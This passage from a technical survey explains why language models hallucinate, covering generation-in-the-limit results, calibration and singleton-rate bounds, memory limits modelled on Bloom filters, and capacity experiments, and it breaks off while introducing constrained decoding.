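Arithmetic progressions show why generating is easier. Suppose K is a progression of whole numbers that continues upward forever, and the algorithm has seen 7 and 19. The step must divide 12, so 31, 43 and 55 all belong to K. The algorithm can keep producing valid numbers without knowing the step or whether the progression has a smallest member.

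This safety reduces breadth, the share of the valid strings that the algorithm can produce. If the step is 4, the numbers 11 and 15 are also valid, but offering them after two examples is risky. More examples can reveal the step, but not whether the progression continues below the smallest number seen. An algorithm that includes the lower numbers is wrong if the progression starts at that smallest number. If it leaves them out and the progression continues downward, it misses infinitely many valid numbers.

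Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm could avoid errors and still cover the whole language. Charikar (2024) proved in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that an algorithm can't, in general, do both. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Limits of Language Generation* for examples drawn at random, and their result covers models that generate one token at a time. If K comes from a collection whose languages can't be identified from examples, no such model can eventually produce every unseen valid string and nothing invalid. A model that did would have K as its set of possible outputs, so one could identify K by testing which strings the model can produce. This is impossible for these collections.

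A useful assistant doesn't need full breadth, because it doesn't have to be able to state every truth. But Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict remains under a slightly weaker requirement, where the model may miss a finite number of valid strings, provided that its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. With negative examples, meaning strings labelled as invalid, a model can achieve both goals for any countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback during post-training could play this role.

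The target language has to be infinite because the algorithm must keep producing new strings forever, and it would eventually run out of them in a finite language. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper that applies the same framework to detecting errors, also restricts the problem to infinite languages for this reason.

If K is finite and repetition is allowed, an algorithm that has seen all of K can reproduce it without error, so the permanent conflict disappears but the temporary one remains. After seeing 7 and 19 from a progression between 1 and 100, an algorithm can't determine whether 13 is valid, so it must either risk an error or leave 13 out.

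### Hallucinating at a limited rate

Kleinberg and Mullainathan require errors to stop altogether. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let errors continue forever but limit the fraction of steps on which they occur. The looser requirement matters only for uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) describes a case involving uncountable collections in which generation can succeed for each of two collections but not for their union.

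One of the constructions by Panigrahi and colleagues is a tree in which every node has two branches. The top node is level 1, and each node on level d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path down the tree. Once the adversary reveals a string from a node, the algorithm can output the node's other strings without error. When they run out, it has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always take the other one. The errors never stop, but their rate falls toward zero because each level has more strings than the last. After 100 levels, the algorithm has made at most 100 errors in 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, or about 2%. After 1,000 levels, the rate is at most about 0.2%.

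Changing the number of branches and strings gives, for every rate above zero and up to 100%, a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. The lowest achievable rate is 100% for the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The adversary always reveals a number larger than any that either side has named, so the algorithm never produces a valid new number.

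Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For one collection of languages, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors while covering a vanishing share of the target language, and no amount of hallucination would increase that share.

These rates describe a game that never ends, so the hierarchy has no finite counterpart. The adversary can still force wrong guesses in a finite tree, for the same reason as in an infinite one: each guess is made without information about the next branch. If the tree stops at level 100, the adversary can cause 99 errors, one each time the path branches.

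### Competing knowledge inside one model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, assumes that a model's internal components each hold partial knowledge and compete to shape the answer, like bidders in an auction. Karpowicz proves that, when the components compete over a fact they all hold, no method of combining them can report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supply, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best answer their knowledge supports. Without that competition, the obstacle disappears. In a version based on probabilities, it arises when components assign different probabilities to the token that occurs. The combined answer then has more confidence than the components justify, but the theorem doesn't imply that the answer is false. The proof doesn't require infinitely many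 possible texts. The conflict can arise even when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", for example if one component gives "yes" a probability of 60% and another gives it 90%, so limiting the model to a short list of answers doesn't remove it.

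## Why errors remain when the set of answers is finite

The diagonal proofs and the language-generation games rely on infinitely many texts to show that errors are permanent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, derives a minimum error rate even for a finite set of plausible texts. This minimum depends on how well a model's probabilities separate true texts from false ones, so it can be low for spelling and high for birthdays.

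### Generation as a yes-or-no problem

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. Training texts follow a distribution p that contains no errors. This is a generous assumption, since real training data contain falsehoods that a model can copy. The base model is a second distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

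err = p̂(E).

A model that always abstains or only repeats its training texts never errs, but its output distribution p̂ is a poor match for p, the distribution the training texts are drawn from. A proof that base models err therefore has to use the fact that pretraining pushes p̂ toward p.

Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test texts come from p and are valid, and the other half are random draws from E. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of test texts that the model misclassifies, then

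err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of texts the model accepts. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often the model produces accepted texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

Suppose the training data contain nothing about a woman's birthday, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, slightly above 1/365, and the model rejects every date. The correct date makes up half of the test, so rejecting it gives err_iiv = 1/2. The model accepts no date, so δ = 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

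The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. A false text above the threshold is misclassified in the test, which adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model produces that text with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the text adds at least twice as much to err.

Below the threshold, the misclassified texts are the valid ones. If they make up a share b of the training distribution, they add b/2 to err_iiv. The share of the model's output that falls below the threshold is within δ of b. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, must be false. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

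Pretraining tends to make δ small. If accepted texts make up 40% of the training distribution but only 30% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training penalty. Training therefore tends to close the gap in any model flexible enough to make this adjustment.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

Calculating the bound requires knowing how many facts the model can't distinguish from falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from a source is absent from the data collected so far. The Good-Turing estimate is the singleton rate, the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

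This works because a singleton appears in only one example, so someone who had seen all the other examples would still find it new. With 200 singletons among 1,000 examples, this is true of 20% of the examples, so about 20% of future examples should also contain new facts.

Kalai and Vempala did not include prompts or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues add both, in a setting where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Knowing one person's birthday then gives no help with anyone else's. With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, any training method produces a model for which, with at least 99% probability,

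err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the 2 is the number of valid responses (the correct answer and "I don't know"). The term with N allows for chance variation in the training sample. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound gives no information. "At least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large datasets.

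The singleton rate matters because it estimates how many questions concern people who never appeared in the data. This doesn't mean that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model could memorize every one of them. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than that of someone known only from an obituary.

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues contrast birthdays with country capitals, which appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is near zero. The bound then allows an error rate of zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Most books and articles are also mentioned in several places, which suggests a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. A low singleton rate therefore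 removes one reason for errors but does not guarantee correct answers.

### Shrinking the list of answers

The theorem has a second half, which shows how a shorter list of answers changes the error rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data. On a question it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most

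sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N,

where |E| is now the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The table applies both formulas to questions about when people were born, with a singleton rate of 20%. It leaves out the sampling terms, sets δ to zero and treats all answers to a question as equally likely.

| Permitted answers | Upper bound for the memorizing model | Lower bound for any model |
|---|---|---|
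| 365 dates | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| 12 months | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 seasons | 15% | none |
| 2 halves of the year | 10% | none |

Going from 365 answers to two cuts the error rate almost in half, although the model lacks the facts for about 20% of the questions in every row. The error rate falls because a guess is right half the time with two options and almost never with 365. The user also learns less from a correct answer, since "the first half of the year" leaves about 180 possible dates.

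The lower bound gives no information for short lists because the term 2/|E| is too large. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so the bound is 20% minus 200%, which is negative. But when nothing in the data favors either option, no method of guessing beats chance on average, so a model that answers all the unseen questions will still get about half of them wrong, or about 10% of the total.

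### Multiple choice without "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound that works for short lists. It applies when each question has C options, exactly one is correct, and abstaining doesn't count as valid. Consider all the models that a given design could produce, such as one neural network with every possible setting of its weights. Each model becomes an Is-It-Valid classifier once someone chooses a threshold, and the threshold no longer has to be 1/|E|. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any of these classifiers achieves. Every model of that design then satisfies

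err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt.

The bound has no calibration term, so making the model over- or underconfident doesn't lower it. The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each answer with exactly the probability the model gives it. It therefore rejects the correct answer as often as the model errs. Correct answers are half of the test, so this adds err/2 to the misclassification rate. Accepted wrong answers add err/(2(C − 1)). At least one threshold does no worse than the average over all thresholds, so opt can't exceed the sum of these two terms. Rearranging gives the bound.

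The factor 2 × (1 − 1/C) is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four, and close to 2 for a very long list. If opt stays the same, cutting a very long list to two options therefore lowers the minimum error rate by at most half.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from only the two before it. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same prompt starting with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities for both. If it picks "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time on the "She" prompt and 70% of the time on the "He" prompt, for an average of 50%. Any other split gives the same average. More training text can't help, because the model can't use "She" or "He" to make this choice.

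Modern models have a milder version of this problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with just a number. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing, spelled the word out and counted reliably. Both models had only a few sensible answers to choose from, so R1 did better because it had a better method of finding the right one.

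Sometimes there is no practical way to find the correct answer. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks the model to decrypt a message encrypted with a secure cipher. Even if there are only 1,000 possible messages, a calibrated model that can't break the cipher gives a wrong decryption at least 99.8% of the time.

### Statements the model has never seen

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration alone is not enough for a model to avoid errors, although the bound with δ suggests it could be. They use Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which has a finite set of statements, no prompts, and at most K facts. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact.

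Das and Srivastava say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Let |U| be the number of unseen statements. At most K of them are facts, so each one is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. If a model can produce even one unseen statement, the chance that it can produce a false one is at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not the model is calibrated. With a million facts and a billion unseen statements, this chance is at least 99.9%. They also prove a bound on the hallucination rate, which for the same numbers gives at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the model's unseen output is false.

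The size of the output space affects these results only through the ratio K/|U|. If a restriction left ten unseen statements, of which up to five could be true, the guaranteed chance of hallucination would drop from 99.9% to 50%. A restriction that removed true and false statements in equal proportion would leave the ratio unchanged and so would not weaken the guarantee.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays but not sums, because a model that has learned addition can work out results it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala themselves found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts, which follow a rule. Das and Srivastava's conclusion that, to avoid hallucination, a model must never innovate therefore holds for arbitrary facts but not for everything a model might say.

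They also ran a small experiment with models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured plausibility rather than truth.

### Experiments with singleton facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory more directly by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Their first experiments used film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 training records with repetition and varied the distribution so that the share of facts that were singletons ranged from almost none to almost all. They trained bigram models, which generate each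 item based on the one before it, and sampled 10,000 records from each model. A sampled record counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the full set of true records.

The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no facts were singletons to about 50% when all of them were. This increase fits the theory, but the hallucination rate was only about half the singleton rate. Since the bound subtracts miscalibration, a 50% hallucination rate when every fact was a singleton is possible only if the models were miscalibrated by about 50 percentage points. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration grew with the singleton rate. They also found that the exact relationship varied between models and datasets, so the singleton rate alone can't predict how often a given model will hallucinate.

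They then increased miscalibration on purpose while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In the bigram models, counting about 6% of the training records twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every record twice had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged.

The later experiments used four small language models, two T5 models and two versions of GPT-2. Miao and Kearns trained them further on 10,000 invented biographies with details such as birth date, hometown and employer, and varied the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. In a test with the singleton rate at 27.65%, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. This cut the smaller T5 model's hallucinations by about 40% and increased its miscalibration.

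The effect of repetition depended on its timing and on the model family. Late repetition reduced hallucinations in the T5 models but increased them in GPT-2. Early repetition reduced GPT-2's hallucinations by 8–10% and left the T5 models' final rate unchanged. Repeating examples at both stages didn't improve any model. The GPT-2 models generate text in the same way as current assistants, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect those assistants.

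Miao and Kearns explain the effect as a shift in confidence. Repetition concentrates the model's probability on facts it has learned well, so it generates uncertain ones less often. They measured hallucination in free generation, where the prompt doesn't ask for particular facts. When they did ask for particular facts, such as a named person's birthday, the error rate stayed about the same as before the repetition. The model thus stated safer facts without having learned more, which is little help to a user who asks about a specific person. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may state the repeated facts too often.

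### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a database of questions and answers connected to a calculator. The system answers stored questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", works out well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the stored answers are correct, it never states a falsehood.

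The example also shows that the size of the output space does not determine whether a system hallucinates. The calculator can return an enormous number of results without error, while a model choosing between the two halves of the year is often wrong. The database and calculator have a reliable way to find each answer they give, and they abstain otherwise.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the system is badly calibrated in the sense of δ. Suppose a model memorizes all the birthdays in its training data and abstains on the rest, with a singleton rate of 20%. The training distribution includes answers to the remaining questions, but the model doesn't give any, so δ is about 20 percentage points. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate leaves a minimum error rate of about zero.

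Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, and their theorem covers only base models that are well calibrated and lack some of the facts. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, though most tests used to compare models reward guessing. The counterexample does not answer Bowen Xu's objection that a system which abstains on every unfamiliar question would be little better than a database.

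### Restricting the set of possible facts

A developer could also build in knowledge about which sets of facts are possible. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, compare this with restricting the models that training can produce. One of their examples uses two lists of 100 statements that share one statement. One list contains all the facts, but nothing in the training method specifies which. The method has to choose between a model that picks statements at random from the first list and one that picks them at random from the second.

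If the training data contain only the shared statement, nothing in them favors either list. For at least one of the two possible truths, the method chooses the wrong model at least half the time, and 99% of what that model can say is false. The restriction to two models causes these hallucinations, because without it the method could have produced a model that only repeats the shared statement and never errs.

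Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for training data that cover much more of the truth, so uninformative data do not fully explain the errors. In their proof, the possible statements are points on a line. Every point in one half of the line is true, as are a large number of scattered points in the other half. Training examples come equally often from both halves, so unless some point appears twice, the data look the same whichever half is completely true. For at least one possible set of true statements, a method that must choose between a model of the left half and a model of the right half will choose wrongly at least a third of the time. The wrong model's output is entirely false, even though every training example was true.

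The positive result restricts the possible truths instead of the models. Its condition uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements that can be true or false in every combination across those possible truths. Suppose the valid statements are all the whole numbers up to some unknown limit. The VC dimension is then 1, because a larger number can't be valid if a smaller one isn't. After seeing 40 and 73, a model can safely produce any whole number up to 73, including ones it hasn't seen.

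Wu and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension d is finite, some training method can bring the hallucination rate below any chosen level ε. The resulting model is at least as informative as the source of its training data, for example by giving as much probability to unseen statements. The method keeps every possible truth that fits the data and searches for the most informative model that would rarely err under any of them. It needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε, and for some collections of truths no method can succeed with substantially fewer. Wu and colleagues give no efficient way to carry out the search. The guarantee also requires the actual truth to belong to the collection the developer assumed.

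Such knowledge can help very little. Suppose, for example, the developer knows that each of a million people has exactly one birthday out of 365. Any combination of birthdays is still possible, so the VC dimension is one million. For a hallucination rate of 1%, the theorem requires on the order of 100 million examples, and that much data would include almost everyone who is likely to come up.

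## Why limited memory causes errors even when the facts are finite

If the training data contain every fact that users will ask about and nothing false, the calibration-based bound gives little reason to expect errors. But the model still has to store those facts in a limited number of weights. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that when there isn't enough room, the best use of the memory is to give some false claims the same score as true ones.

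The setup makes the task as easy as possible. There are u plausible claims, and n of them, chosen at random, are facts. In this closed world, the model is trained on all the facts, and every other claim counts as false. The model only has to score a given claim between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact, rather than compose an answer. Accepting a false claim counts as a hallucination.

### Bloom filters

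Computer scientists have studied this task since 1970, when Burton Bloom published a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. One of his examples was a program that hyphenates words. Simple rules work for 90% of the 500,000 words in a dictionary, but the program has to look up the other 50,000 on a slow disk. A small filter in fast memory can identify the words that need a lookup.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a word, the program runs it through several hash functions, which turn it into positions that look random but are always the same for that word. The program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a word, it finds the word's positions the same way and reads those bits. If any of them is 0, the word is not in the set. If they are all 1, the word is probably in the set, but other words may have set those bits. The filter therefore accepts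 every word in the set and a few that don't belong to it. In Bloom's program, such a false positive only causes an unnecessary lookup.

More bits make false positives rarer. A filter that must accept every stored item and at most a share q of all other items needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per stored item, if the other items vastly outnumber the stored ones. A Bloom filter uses about 1.44 times this minimum (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008, *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*).

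The minimum follows from a counting argument. Imagine a filter that accepts a quarter of all claims. A random set of n facts falls entirely within that quarter with a probability of about (1/4)^n. To have a suitable quarter available for nearly every possible set of facts, the filter needs about 4^n different states, and telling 4^n states apart takes 2n bits. A false acceptance rate of 25% therefore costs 2 bits per fact. In general, b bits per fact give

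q = 2^(−b).

Ten bits per fact bring the rate down to 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, but that can still be a lot of false claims. If the facts are 10,000 of the 10^13 possible 13-digit codes, a model with 2 bits per fact accepts about 2.5 trillion false codes, and a model with 10 bits accepts about 10 billion.

### Why some falsehoods share a score with the facts

A Bloom filter answers only "yes" or "no", while a language model can express degrees of confidence. Guo and Li extend the result to scores by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If P(s) is the share of facts that receive the score s, and Q(s) is the share of non-facts that receive it, then

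KL = the sum, over all scores s, of P(s) × log₂(P(s)/Q(s)).

The theorem covers the limit in which facts are a vanishing share of all claims. The memory needed per fact is then the smallest KL divergence, of the distribution of scores for facts from that for non-facts, that the permitted errors allow. No method can use less, but some get arbitrarily close. Suppose every fact gets a score of 0.8, a quarter of the non-facts also get 0.8, and the rest get 0. The divergence is then log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If no non-fact shared a score with any fact, the divergence would be infinite.

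Guo and Li then find the best scores for a given amount of memory when the penalty is logarithmic, as it is in language model training. The only solution gives the same score x to all facts and to a share q = 2^(−b) of the non-facts, and 0 to the remaining non-facts.

A model that minimizes the penalty gives a claim a score of 0 if its memory is enough to rule the claim out. Otherwise, nothing in the memory distinguishes the claim from a fact, so the two must share a score. A threshold low enough to accept the facts therefore also accepts the falsehoods that share their score. If the model stored some facts more precisely than others, doubtful claims could get middling scores, and a threshold could then remove them. But the proof shows that any such arrangement has a higher penalty for the same memory.

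How high the shared score is depends on how heavily training weights the facts. If facts count w times as much as non-facts, the penalty is smallest at

x = w/(w + q).

With 2 bits per fact and equal weights, the shared score x is 1/1.25, or 80%. It rises to 94% if facts count four times as much and drops to about 4% if they count a hundredth as much. The theorem guarantees that facts and some falsehoods get the same score, but that score is high only if training puts enough weight on recognizing facts. A model with a shared score of 4% would sound unsure of everything, including what it was taught.

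A model can also accept fewer falsehoods by rejecting some of the facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, a follow-up that shares an author with the first paper, give a simple limit for this case. If the model accepts a share α of the facts, then

q ≥ 2^(−(b + h(α))/α),

where h(α) = α log₂(1/α) + (1 − α) log₂(1/(1 − α)). With 2 bits per fact and half the facts rejected, h(α) is 1 and the limit is 2^(−6), or about 1.6%. Giving up half the facts can thus reduce false acceptances from 25% to about 1.6%. This is a large gain for a cautious assistant, but its users would get no answer to half the questions it was trained on.

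### How a smaller set of claims helps

Both formulas assume that facts are extremely rare. In a finite world, a model can avoid errors completely if it has enough memory to record which claims are true. When facts are sparse, this takes about

log₂(u/n) + 1.44 bits per fact.

Storing 10,000 facts drawn from 10^13 possible codes takes about 31 bits per fact, of which log₂(10^9) accounts for 29.9. For a large set of claims in which a share p is true, the exact requirement is h(p)/p bits per fact, where h is the binary entropy function. This comes to 4.7 bits when one claim in ten is true.

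The table covers a set of 10,000 facts. The last column gives the lowest possible false acceptance rate, calculated from Guo and Li's formula for finite sets, for a model that accepts every fact but has only 2 bits of memory per fact.

| Plausible claims | Share that are true | Bits per fact for error-free storage | False acceptance rate with 2 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1 in a billion | 31.3 | 25% |
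| 1 million | 1% | 8.1 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4.7 | 21% |
| 33,333 | 30% | 2.9 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 2.0 | 0% |

Reducing the number of possible claims from ten trillion to a million cuts the memory needed for perfect storage by about three quarters, but it barely helps a model that has only 2 bits per fact. The lecture notes *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023) describe the same property in Bloom filters, whose size depends on the number of stored items and the error rate but not on how many other items exist. The false acceptance rate falls substantially only once a large share of the possible claims is true. A required format such as "13 digits" leaves that share far too small.

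Avoiding errors by forgetting items also takes a lot of memory. Allowing 2 bits for each of 10,000 codes gives 20,000 bits in total, enough to store an exact list of only about 560 codes. *A Space Lower Bound for Approximate Membership with Duplicate Insertions or Deletions* (2024) proves that a filter with no false positives can reduce its memory by little more than the fraction of items it leaves out. Guo and Li describe this as the absence of a "reverse Bloom filter", which would use little memory and might forget items but would never accept a wrong one.

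Limiting a model to a fixed list of answers can reduce the memory each fact takes. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) studies questions with K equally likely answers. Perfect recall then takes log₂ K bits per fact, which is 8.5 bits for a birthday, 3.6 for a birth month and 1 for which half of the year someone was born in. With less memory, some errors on facts from the training data are unavoidable. At 0.32 bits per fact, the minimum error rate is 65% with ten possible answers, and the same formula gives 18% with two. Guessing alone would give error rates of 90% and 50%, so the shorter list helps both because guesses succeed more often and because each answer takes less memory.

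### Experiments

Guo and Li tested the predictions on very small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters to serve as facts and trained networks to score strings. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. Guo and Li give the number of possible strings as 26^15, but in an appendix they put the share that are facts at about 0.3%, which would mean only about 5 million possible strings. Storing the facts without error would take 58 bits per fact with the larger count and 10 with the smaller, and either is far more than these networks could hold.

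The networks gave high scores to the facts and to a visible share of the non-facts. The KL divergence for these scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. This gap was larger when training put little weight on facts, because the scores of both groups then spread out instead of gathering at one value. Giving facts more weight improved recall but increased false acceptances. In one pair of runs, the losses matched those of an ideal model that accepts 33% of non-facts when the weights are equal and 40% when facts count four times as much.

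The theory also held up fairly well when Guo and Li made facts more common. The runs were 12–17% above the minimum with 3% of strings true, and 40–45% above it with 30% true. One of the runs at 30% had a KL divergence of 3.9 bits per fact, although 2.9 bits are enough to store the whole set without error, so KL divergence is no longer a good measure of memory at that density.

In a second experiment, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of new ones. The 10,000 facts were either random 13-digit IDs or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and correct check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their form. All twelve runs came within 14–22% of the minimum, with ISBNs and random IDs in the same range. Pretraining made the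 model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off. The theory predicts this for sparse facts, and true numbers are extremely rare in both sets, even though the rules for constructing false ISBNs allow at most 2 billion numbers, compared with 10^13 IDs.

The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, while the small transformers stored about 2. Guo and Li attribute the difference to LoRA, which makes only local adjustments to a frozen model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) suggests a more specific reason, which is that Guo and Li's adapters were attached only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. In Tan, Du and Feng's tests, adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a small base model, but adapters attached only to the attention layers of the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B stored just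 0.53.

At 2 bits per parameter, the larger adapter could have held about 418,000 bits, while an exact record of the 10,000 IDs takes about 313,000. In practice it stored about 3.5 bits per fact. At that level, a model that accepts every fact has a false acceptance rate of at least about 9%. The errors therefore show the effect of using little memory for a set of facts, without establishing that a network of that size lacked room for them.

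Wang, Xu and Guo used LoRA to teach Qwen3-8B varying numbers of random names, each paired with a random digit, and then asked for the digits. With few pairs, the model recalled nearly all of them. As the number of pairs grew, the error rate on pairs it had been trained on rose toward the 90% expected from guessing. Errors rose later with larger adapters, and also when several questions depended on the same fact. The experiment supports the general pattern but not the exact formula, since adapter size is only a rough stand-in for bits of memory.

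### How much a model can store

The most widely used estimate of a model's memory comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained models on them from scratch. Because the facts were random, they could calculate how many bits a model must contain to recall them as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

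The figure requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was useless for the task, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures, but marking the useful text with a special token raised this to half. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made no difference, but using 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

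Two bits per parameter is a reasonable rule of thumb for well-trained models, but the true figure depends on the design, the data and the length of training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random sequences of tokens. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for another family of transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters even with 100 passes over the data.

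Guo and Li argue that the memory available for any particular set of random facts is far smaller than a model's total capacity. A 2-billion-parameter model may therefore fail to store 10,000 codes, even if it can hold around 4 billion bits in total. Grammar, reasoning and other regularities compete for the same weights, and the model learns them first because they reduce the training penalty on far more text. Common training techniques also discourage pure memorization.

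Xu, Guo and colleagues tested this competition with small transformers that learned random facts along with conclusions that follow by rule. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the number of facts and conclusions fixed. Models of the same size then accepted more false claims about the random facts, but larger models were less affected.

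Guo and Li also cite a study by Pan and colleagues that used 400,000 invented profiles. A model with 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, and it produced fluent but wrong profiles for many of the others. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could store more than 1,200 bits per profile, while each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains just under 50 bits of random detail. If Pan's profiles contained a similar amount, the model had enough total capacity, and it failed because these people appeared too rarely in training to be stored well. A larger network would not necessarily fix such errors, but more training on the rare facts might, and Guo and Li recommend it.

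### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to facts that must be memorized one by one, not to sums and other results that follow from a rule. Even partial patterns, such as names that suggest a nationality, reduce the bits required. The theorem describes the best possible scores, which training may not reach.

The theorem's error rate is an average over all false claims, each counted equally. An assistant answers a question rather than judging random claims, and the outcome depends on which of the few answers it considers plausible happens to have a high score. A false acceptance rate of 0.1% over 10^13 codes therefore can't be converted into a rate of wrong answers in conversation. Restricting an assistant's output to "yes" and "no" would still remove none of these errors, because the judge in the theorem makes them while limited to those two answers.

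The bound applies only to information held in the model's weights. An exact record of the 10,000 random IDs takes about 39 kilobytes, and a plain text file with one ID per line takes about 140 kilobytes. A model that can look up the IDs in such a file, as in retrieval, doesn't need to store any of them in its weights.

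## Forcing outputs into a format or a list: what constrained decoding removes

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format or lead to an answer outside a list of permitted answers. This completely rules out some hallucinations, such as names that are not on the list, but it does not prevent errors that fit the format.

### How the mask works

Developers first specify the permitted outputs. For a list of names, the software builds a prefix tree, in which each branch adds one token and each complete path spells one name. For data records, developers write a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each can hold. Programming languages need a grammar, a set of rules that can also handle nesting, such as brackets inside brackets.

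Suppose the permitted answers are Austria, Australia and Norway, made up of the tokens "Austr", "ia", "alia", "Nor" and "way". Each step of generation then works as follows:

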